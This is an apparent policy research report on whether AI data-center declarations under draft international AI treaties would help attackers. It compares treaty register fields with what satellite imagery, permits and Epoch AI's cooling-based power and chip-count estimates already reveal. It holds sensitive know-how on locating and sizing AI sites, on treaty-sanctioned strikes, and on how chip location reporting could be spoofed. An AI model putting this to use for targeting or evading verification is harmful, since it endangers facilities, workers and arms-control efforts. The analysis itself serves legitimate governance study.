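# What declarations of AI computing sites would add to what satellites and public records already show a potential attacker

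## What an attacker would need to know, and who already knows it

International agreements to limit AI development are so far only proposals. Several focus on hardware, because training the most powerful AI systems takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which can be counted in the buildings that house them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and verify the restriction by tracking chips. Tracking would probably begin with a declaration, in which each state formally tells the other parties or an international body what AI computing sites it has and what they hold.

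One objection to declaring AI computing sites is that a state that feared a rival's AI program could use the rival's declaration as a list of targets. The worry is realistic, since Iranian drones struck Amazon-owned data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 (Balents 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*). But much of what a declaration would contain already appears in permits, company filings, press reports and satellite images that anyone can buy. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what an attacker would learn from the declaration that it did not already know from other sources.

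### What stands on an AI campus

Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a public database of AI data centers compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) as one data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. A site with several such buildings is a campus.

The data halls are the big buildings that hold the servers. The chips sit in cabinets called racks, and a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them and is a little over two meters tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant carries it from the chips to water, and large chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors.

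*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the rest of the plant. Substations convert power from the grid. Some campuses also generate their own electricity, often with gas turbines, and most have rows of backup generators, usually diesel. A smaller office building normally stands near the entrance. All this takes a lot of land and labor. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

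The usual measure of a site's size is IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. In late November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI put at 1,246 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, followed at 1,037 megawatts, and Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The figures for the sites are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

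The figures also go out of date fast. Epoch AI's ranking of November 6 put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, but by the end of the month the estimate for Colossus 2 was 300 megawatts higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If a state declared its sites only once a year, its declaration would understate the size of its industry for much of that year.

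### What a declaration is for

Arms control has long used declarations. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a typical declaration as covering the location, number, characteristics and status of the equipment a treaty limits. States often make their first declaration when the treaty enters into force, which sets a baseline, and then report changes at intervals. If a state declares 35,000 troops and has promised to cut them by 10 percent a year, its later reports should show the cut. Under nuclear safeguards, states similarly report the amount and location of all the nuclear material on their territory, and international inspectors then check these accounts on site, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains.

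Declarations are appealing partly because they save money. UNIDIR points out that continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections do the job well enough for much less. Declarations also give inspectors an agreed starting point. Without one, an inspector who finds 40,000 chips in a building cannot tell whether that is too many.

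The more detailed a declaration is, the more it gives away. Fetter (2003), in *Stockpile declarations*, sorted possible declarations of nuclear warheads into four levels of detail: national totals, totals by type and status, an inventory for each facility, and an entry for each warhead. Fetter did not apply these levels to AI, but the equivalents might be a national total of chips, a breakdown by model and by whether the chips are in use, an inventory for each campus, and the serial number and location of every chip. Inspections become possible only once a state names its facilities. Fetter's concern about attack also becomes serious at that point, because a state whose weapons could not survive a first strike may depend on a rival's uncertainty about where they are.

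Fetter also described a partial solution, in which states would exchange complete declarations in encrypted form and release the keys in stages, starting with the totals. Each state would be committed to its full declaration from the start, but most of the detail would stay unreadable until the parties trusted each other more.

### The seven parts of a target picture

"Knowing about a target" can mean several things, and a declaration would not add equally to all of them. US military doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), defines a target by the function it performs for the adversary and ties its importance to the objective that a commander is pursuing. US intelligence standards, in ODNI's *ICD 203*, require analysts to state how confident they are, and list incomplete information, old information and possible deception among the things that can affect that confidence.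 Applied to AI computing sites, these ideas give a target picture with seven parts:

1. Existence: that there is an AI computing site at all.
2. Location: where it is.
3. Function: what the site does and for whom, for example training new models, serving customers or military work.
4. Importance: how much its owner, or its country, would lose without it.
5. Interior: what is inside, above all the type and number of chips and how the operator has divided them among buildings.
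6. Current state: whether the site is finished, powered and running.
7. Confidence: how sure the attacker is of each of the other six, and whether the attacker's list of sites is complete.

Outsiders can be well informed about some of these and badly informed about others at the same site. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the change along with a revised view of which chips were inside. The estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. An observer could therefore have been about right on Wuhu's existence, location and electrical size, but still have put its computing capacity at nearly twice the later estimate. A site's function can be just as unclear, since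 Epoch AI concedes that once a data center is built, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using its computers.

A site's importance is different because nobody can judge it from that site alone. A campus with a million H100-equivalents matters far more if it holds half of a country's computing capacity than if it holds a twentieth, so an attacker needs an idea of the total. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but it did not show where the rest was.

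Confidence therefore belongs on the list as a separate item. Fetter makes this point in a footnote about declarations that give only totals. Suppose an adversary has located a certain number of warheads through its own intelligence work, and the other side then declares that number as its whole stock. The adversary now knows it has found them all, even though the declaration gave no locations, and might be bold enough to attack. A national total of AI chips could give the same confidence to an intelligence agency that had already found most of the campuses and was unsure about the rest. The comparison is imperfect because data halls, unlike warheads, can't be moved between declarations. An AI site's location is therefore easier to learn and stays accurate for longer, so more of a declaration's value to an attacker lies in the other items on the list.

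### Three kinds of reader

The same declaration would add a lot for one reader and next to nothing for another.

A major power uses its own satellites and other remote sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means, to watch another state without that state's cooperation. UNIDIR notes that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state can find out, including through spies. A major power also reads open sources, so it knows at least as much about a rival's sites as public trackers show. How much more it knows is secret, so outside researchers cannot measure it. Anyone who counts the differences between a draft declaration and Epoch AI's database will therefore tend to overstate what Washington or Beijing would learn from the declaration.

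That minimum also varies by country. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits and company filings are plentiful. A Chinese analyst using only the internet can therefore learn more about American sites than an American analyst can about Chinese ones, although the American government has powerful satellites to make up the difference.

A smaller state or an armed group may have only open sources, but these can reveal a lot about a site. The August 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) names the owner, three companies that use the site and two models of Nvidia chip. It dates the construction from the clearing of the land in February 2025 onward, and some of its chip counts come from the company's own filing to investors. Few sites are this well documented. The Federation of American Scientists found no single comprehensive public database of data-center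 locations, and the partial lists vary in accuracy. A declaration could fill gaps for a small state or armed group that managed to see it. UNIDIR describes treaties that restrict such data to the parties or to a designated international body. Under those terms, an armed group would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the declaration, while a small state that had joined the agreement might be entitled to receive it.

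Declarations are meant for an international inspectorate. It has no spies, and it receives national intelligence only when governments choose to share it. The United States gave the UN inspectors in Iraq satellite photographs and the use of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, but UNIDIR warns that an inspectorate that relies on one or a few countries may compromise its impartiality. A declaration would add far more to an inspectorate's knowledge than to a major power's. The inspectorate is not an attacker, and its staff usually have a legal duty to keep sensitive information confidential. The risk is that they fail to, and that the inspectorate's files reach a government that would not otherwise have had them.

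### Two opposed answers

Some analysts think a declaration would add almost nothing, because the sites are too big to hide. Epoch AI argues that the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, is a poor comparison for AI because a gigawatt campus needs thousands of construction workers from many organizations and its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also calls the massive chillers hard to hide. According to the notes to Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. These arguments are convincing about the existence and location of large sites. The same notes treat smaller data centers as a different case, and Epoch AI says that sites below 100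 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount of power. The size of a site's chillers also doesn't show whose models are running there.

Others hold that a declaration would tell even a state with excellent satellites which of its guesses are right, which sites it has missed and what the buildings contain. The best precedent is New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. American satellites had watched Russian missile forces for decades, yet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation maintains that the treaty's data exchanges, notifications and other cooperative measures gave the United States information it could not get any other way, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile or bomber. The Center was arguing for the treaty, but the comparison is useful because satellites cannot see warheads inside a nose cone or chips inside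 a building. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor who asked for chip inventories, network traffic and records of use could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and which facilities support national-security work. Those records contain much more than a list of sites, so this risk applies to the most intrusive agreements. But Daley also argues that a rival could learn a lot from even a narrow report by combining it with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring and supply-chain movements, and could analyze the report again years later with better tools.

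## What draft agreements would have states declare

Researchers wrote the draft agreements that spell out what states would declare about their AI chips, and no government has adopted any of them. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also wrote a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty draft's writers say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they call many of their numbers best guesses. Both texts are still useful because they give thresholds, deadlines and lists of fields that can be compared with what outsiders already know.

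### Which chips count

Both texts would require states to declare covered chip clusters. The MIRI draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or are in servers connected by links that can carry more than 25 gigabits per second.

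This threshold is very low. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single 72-chip Nvidia rack exceeds the threshold, and so do three standard eight-chip servers in one building.

MIRI's researchers set the limit for undeclared clusters at 16 H100s because of how long training takes. Their agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and supervise runs above 10^22. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore reach the supervised range, but would find a banned run impractical. Very few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists.

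Huawei's site in Wuhu, which Epoch AI most recently estimated at 53,000 H100-equivalents, is more than 3,000 times the size of the smallest cluster a state would have to declare. Because the threshold is so low, a full declaration would list the famous campuses along with many university machines, company server rooms and government clusters that public trackers mostly leave out.

Some of those clusters would be military. Article V has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies, although MIRI's researchers recognize that these organizations may not want any monitoring. Article VII would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, but states would still have to list those facilities. A rival would probably learn more from the address of one unpublicized military cluster than from those of ten commercial campuses.

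### What the register would contain

The MIRI draft would give each state 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate and inventory its covered clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities. By the same deadline, the state would submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the international body that would coordinate verification. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the links that connect them. States would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

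A state that wanted to move AI chips, even within its own borders, would give at least 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. Broken and surplus chips would stay in the register until the technical body had arranged to certify their destruction. These rules would keep the register more current than the yearly declaration considered earlier, and it would sometimes record moves before they happened. A satellite can show that a new hall has a roof and chillers, but a transfer notice would reveal when the chips were due to arrive.

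Consolidation would mostly affect small owners. Large data centers could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running permitted work under supervision. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to consolidate further. The final list would therefore have fewer sites than the first inventory, with more computing power at each on average.

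The draft also asks states to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except those that support the chips, to make it easier to verify what the chips are doing. But this would also make a site's function less ambiguous than it is now, because a declared facility would be used for little besides AI.

An appendix suggests that the 120-day deadline is optimistic. Under its schedule, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because a few large sites hold most of the chips. It also means the earliest entries would largely confirm what a major power probably already knew, while less familiar sites would appear later.

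Article V would not require states to list the owner's name, the site's electrical capacity or a floor plan in the register, but much of this would come out anyway once verification began. Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of how the chips are used, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and statements by operators about their workloads. Under Article IV, each state would also report every training run above 10^22 operations in its jurisdiction, including those of private companies, before the run started. The report would come with the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the run's size. Together these records would show whether a site was running and what it was working on, which is the information about a target that goes out of date fastest.

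MIRI's researchers also describe a more gradual route to the full agreement. In an early stage, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other once a year what their most consequential AI systems are for, what hardware each runs on, and where the data centers are and how much capacity they have. Other countries could volunteer the number of their data centers above an agreed size. These disclosures would contain much less than the declarations under the full agreement. They would also begin before any limits on training, so for a while the two states would reveal data center locations without getting any restraint in return.

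### Who would receive it

Who receives the declarations matters at least as much as what they contain. Article X of the MIRI draft would require the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, including declarations, registers, monitoring data and inspection results, to the United States and China unfiltered. This is because neither government would trust an international organization's word, and each would want its own intelligence agencies to check. The draft requires precautions to protect state and commercial secrets, but these can only keep the data from third parties, so the United States and China would each hold the other's complete register.

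The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies calls for almost the same register, but states would send it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and no clause gives rival governments the whole of it. The agency would have to protect confidential information and would share details of a declared training run only if it judged that the run broke the treaty. These protections are incomplete, since the text also provides for sharing information with the parties while consolidation is under way. A government that wanted a rival's full list would still probably need a leak or a spy inside the agency.

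The nearest precedent for judging the risk of a leak is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes the agency's 1998 history of its own safeguards, which reported no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970. That is encouraging, although the IAEA was reporting on itself and could not have counted spies it never detected.

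### Consolidation as a means of enforcement

Two remarks in the commentary on Article V from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bear on the objection that a declaration is a list of targets.

Intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centers are. The commentary roughly estimates that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. It is unclear how easy sites with 1,000 chips are to find, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. These judgments are based on the size of the buildings, their power draw and press coverage, and the commentary does not test them. If they are roughly right, declarations would give the United States and China few new addresses of large sites but many of small ones.

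The other remark is that gathering chips into declared facilities would make it easier to "destroy" them if a state kept violating the treaty. The MIRI draft has nearly the same sentence, with "disable" in place of "destroy", and adds that the credible prospect of such action should deter cheating.

Article XII, which is much the same in both texts, sets out what this could involve. If there is credible evidence that anyone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the rules, a party may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party should try sanctions and similar measures first, and any action must be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must publish a statement naming the assets it has targeted and the conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action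 as a provocation.

MIRI's researchers therefore accept part of the objection. They treat it as an advantage of their design that declared sites are easier to attack, because the threat of attack helps to enforce the agreement. The remaining worry is that a party could use the same data for some other purpose, such as crippling a rival's economy or starting a war. The commentary on Article V discusses smuggling, concealment and the burden on small owners, but not this risk. The introduction to the draft does say that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

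The safeguards against misuse mostly operate after a strike. The Executive Council would review each protective action and could respond if it found the action unjustified. But in the MIRI draft the council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. Review looks stronger in the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, where the council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority. An agreement that gave two states the registers would be easier to defend if a wider group held the power of review.

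A state could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A state that left without doing so could face protective actions, and its rivals would still have a register no more than about three months old.

### The START I precedent

The earliest precedent MIRI's researchers cite is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties provided inventories of their capital ships and the tonnage of each. The closest parallel is START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which included a classified Agreement on Exchange of Coordinates and Site Diagrams. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their declared strategic arms. The agreement went further than the MIRI draft in one respect, since the draft's register has no diagrams.

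The precedent is strong evidence that bitter rivals can exchange exact locations without making the exchange public. Baker also relies on it, arguing that states may consider the locations of their data centers sensitive, but that similar or worse concerns proved manageable in the nuclear case. Nearly every state has disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers disclosed their nuclear bases. Baker's concern, however, is that spies and saboteurs might get at data and software. Sabotage overlaps with targeting, but tampering with a server is a different threat from a missile aimed at the building.

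START I is a less comfortable model in another respect. According to Baker, either side could disperse its nuclear forces in a crisis and suspend almost the whole verification system while it did so. The treaty said this should be rare, but set no limit on the number, frequency or length of dispersals, because both sides wanted to be sure their forces would survive. Each superpower had therefore agreed to tell the other where its weapons were in normal times, but could stop in a crisis, when sharing their locations was most dangerous.

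A data center has no equivalent. The MIRI draft does allow emergency transfers of chips for safety or security reasons, with notice to follow as soon as practicable. That might save a few racks, but operators could not empty in a few days a campus that took many months to build and fill, and the buildings, substations and cooling plant would stay behind. START I shows that states will exchange coordinates if they think their forces could survive an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so for assets that can't move.

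### Floor plans and room functions

Baker also describes declarations of a facility's design, which the MIRI register leaves out. The IAEA requires states to report design information about their nuclear facilities, such as floor plans. Inspectors compare the building with the plans during construction and afterward by looking around, taking simple measurements and studying satellite images. This helps ensure that the layout does not make cheating easy, and it lets the agency plan its visits.

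In an appendix, Baker describes how the same method might apply to AI chips. States would tell an international organization the existence, location, technical specifications and identifiers of their most advanced AI chips, and would also tell it about the machines that make them. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in certain places, such as factories, data centers and storage facilities, or in transit between them. Inspectors at a data center would check that the server rooms held the chips on the list and that other rooms held none. To allow this, the operator might declare the function of each room. Baker offers the scheme to show that verification could work with familiar methods, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

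Detailed declarations help verification because, as Baker explains, a false declaration is easier to expose if it is specific. If a state reports only a national total of missiles, a rival would need to know about many bases to catch a lie, whereas one inspection can disprove a false figure for a single base. But specific figures are also more useful to an attacker. A floor plan would be the clearest example, since it shows a layout that satellites cannot see and companies seldom have reason to publish in full. Inspectors could do much of the same work by consulting the plan on site and leaving it there. The MIRI draft already has a similar rule for training data and code, which inspectors may not take away.

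### Whether a state could declare less

Some verification methods would reveal less than a register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of keeping track of chips. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Or the chips can report their own location, for example by exchanging signals with servers around the world while the verifier times the replies. The second method may give only a chip's general location and wouldn't require anyone to enter the building.

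Declaring a general location instead of an address would be far safer for a small cluster that nobody has noticed, but it would make little difference for a gigawatt campus, because anyone with a satellite image could find the buildings. The method also isn't ready. It would need new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. The MIRI draft estimates that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on inspections, which require an address.

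Scher and Thiergart also propose that data centers keep a registry of the work their chips have done, which a verifier could check by re-running some of it. Their executive summary emphasizes keeping workloads and AI models secret, but does not mention the danger of a physical attack on a declared site.

### A reporting duty that already exists

The European Union already collects data on individual data centers under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires owners and operators to report every year if their site has at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand. The MIRI draft's threshold is sixteen H100 chips, which draw about 11 kilowatts, not counting the rest of their servers, so the EU's threshold is some 45 times higher.

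The directive's list covers the site's name, owner and operators, opening date, municipality, floor area, installed power, data traffic, and measures of performance such as energy and water use. It does not include the type or number of AI chips. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, which is the reverse of the approach in MIRI's Article V.

The rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024 make aggregated figures public but keep the reports of individual data centers confidential. The EU's example supports the view that governments can collect site-level data from private operators every year without publishing it, but it does not show that rival states would exchange such data, because the EU's members are allies or close partners and the Commission is not a military power.

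### The fields compared

The table compares the main fields with the seven parts of the target picture. The fields reveal more together than separately because a complete register also gives the national total, on which importance and confidence depend.

| Declared field | Where it appears | Part of the target picture | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | MIRI draft; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies; Baker; EU rules (municipality only) | Existence and location | MIRI draft: technical body, then the United States and China in full. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and Baker: an international agency. EU: authorities only |
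| Owner | EU rules | Function (for whom the site works) | EU authorities |
| Power | EU rules; early-stage disclosures in the MIRI draft (as "capacities"), later on-site measurements | Importance; current state, if inspectors measure it continuously | EU authorities; the United States and China |
| Chip type and count | MIRI draft; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies; Baker | Interior and importance | As for the address, except that the EU does not collect it |
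| Building or room function | Baker | Function and interior | An international agency |
| Floor plan | Baker, from nuclear practice | Interior | An international agency |
| Transfers | MIRI draft; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Current state, and changes to the interior before they happen | MIRI draft: technical body, then the United States and China. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: an international agency |

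## How closely outsiders can estimate power and chip counts

A site's chip count seems harder for outsiders to learn than most other facts a state might declare, because companies seldom publish how many chips they have installed at a particular site. Outsiders have to estimate it from what they can observe, chiefly the building's cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this, in enough detail to show where errors arise and roughly how large they are.

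### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI starts with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, an entry in another database or a social media post. The lead can be vague. Press reports placed some Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found some likely buildings and recognized them because they looked like an Amazon site the researchers already knew in Indiana. The search is much harder without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that even the largest data centers may look too generic for an analyst to find from images alone.

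To confirm that a building is an AI data center, the researchers look for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. A warehouse can have the same shape and size but is unlikely to have all three.

They then count the cooling units and the fans on each, which takes sharp images, with pixels no more than 30 centimeters across. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. The number of units then gives the IT power:

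*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The division is necessary because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

*Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The default is 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

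None of this identifies the chips. Occasionally a company has disclosed them, but usually Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened. It keeps a separate database of which companies have bought which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. The last step is to divide:

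*Chip count = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

Both overheads come from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. According to Epoch AI, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips alone, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. Switches and management machines outside the servers add another 14 percent, for a combined overhead of 1.74. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches an AI chip.

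To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's chip count into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each in 8-bit arithmetic, then divides by the speed of an H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second.

In this report's own example, which uses Epoch AI's factors, a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. The combined overhead brings the total to 1,740 watts per chip, so the building holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to be right to within a factor of 1.4. An error of that size would put the true count as low as about 41,000 or as high as about 80,000.

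That range reflects only the error in the power estimate and assumes that the observer has identified the chip correctly. Uncertainty about the overhead matters less. For an earlier dataset, described in *Estimation*, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 1.82 to allow for other hardware. With that figure, the building in the example would hold about 55,000 chips.

### How well the power estimates have held up

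Epoch AI's closest match is at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document put the towers' nominal flow at 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the standard conversions. The two figures differ by less than 1 percent.

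The match confirms the building's cooling capacity but not its IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each finished building at only 79 megawatts of IT power. An observer who simply applied the formula to the towers would have estimated at least 175 megawatts, more than twice as much. Cooling overhead can't explain the gap, because at a Google site it should be a factor of between 1 and 1.2. Presumably the towers have a lot of spare capacity, or Epoch AI gave more weight to other evidence.

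Omaha is one of two sites where the researchers could compare their estimate with the true cooling capacity, and they call both estimates near-perfect. At other sites, they compared the model's estimates with other reference values, such as the power implied by a known number of chips. Those estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data, so the resulting range is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be. Product specifications also suggest that a unit's real capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast their fans are turning. Epoch AI hasn't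 seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates a site's IT power at 100 megawatts, the true value is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts.

Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range of estimates. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of power capacity, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. Dividing that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power.

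At Abilene, it was harder to tell how many of the buildings were running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gave the campus 421 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, when four of its eight buildings had roofs but Epoch AI had not yet confirmed that they were operational. The version updated in November gives 824 megawatts. An analyst who had assumed in March that every finished shell was a working building would have overstated the site's capacity by a factor of two. Drone video and thermal images sometimes help show which buildings are running. At Omaha, Epoch AI assumed that the third building was operational from the end of June 2026 because images from mid-May showed little construction left to do.

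### What permits add

Permits are one of the best sources on power, at least in the United States. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Operators often size the backup to carry the site's full load, in which case the permit roughly gives the peak power. A site that burns gas for its main or backup supply also needs a permit for the turbines, and those applications can include blueprints, the number of buildings planned, the address and the owner.

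Permits are becoming less informative about the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI reports that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, and that this is increasingly true at these sites. Permits also record plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. Whether permits are published varies by local government and even more by country, so an analyst may find none online.

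Operators also do not always stay within their permits. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, and found emissions far above what the permit implied. The measurements also tracked the plant's output as it increased, which a permit cannot show.

### The mistake at Fairwater

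Fairwater is the clearest case of the method going wrong. When Microsoft announced the site, it gave neither the exact number of chips nor the expected power consumption, according to Tom's Hardware. It did say that the cooling system would use 172 fans, each 20 feet (about six meters) across, which is close to the size of the fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha. Epoch AI's researchers modeled the equipment as evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they knew was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

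Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the operating site at 369 megawatts. The evidence it lists includes satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, but not the cooling model. The researchers caught the error only because the result was absurd. If the same confusion had produced an estimate of 300 megawatts for a 150-megawatt site, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

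Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, and described its Fairwater figures as more speculative than its others. The current projection is 2,263 megawatts for 2028. The gap is smaller than it looks because the older figure seems to include cooling and other overheads, and adding those to the newer figure gives roughly 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts.

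### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, before Epoch AI published any of this, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had earlier surveyed the data center industry, argued with good reason that satellite images had limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, the number and type of chips and the power consumption were all hard to determine from an image.

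Later work has largely answered them on power, at least for big sites with visible cooling. A factor of 1.4 is a wide margin in engineering, but it is small enough to judge whether a campus is among the largest in the world. However, these are estimates of capacity, not actual consumption.

Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type. Epoch AI cannot see which chips are in a building, so it relies on sales records instead. This works reasonably well for the big American companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. But knowing what a company owns does not show which of its buildings the chips went to.

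Estimates of a building's computing capacity depend heavily on which chips it is assumed to hold. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI gives each of the three finished buildings 79 megawatts of IT power. It estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which opened two years later, holds about 111,000. The whole difference comes from the assumption that Google filled the newer building with newer chips. That is very plausible, but if Google had put older chips there, or had since replaced the ones in the first building, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of nearly three, and a satellite image would probably look the same. Epoch AI corrected an error of this kind when it revised its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu.

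Using ownership data to estimate the chips at a site also risks circular reasoning. Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon draw partly on its analysis of Amazon's, so it can't use those figures to estimate the chips in the same buildings. Epoch AI says it relies only on the independent parts of the ownership data, which avoids this problem but leaves it with less evidence for these two companies.

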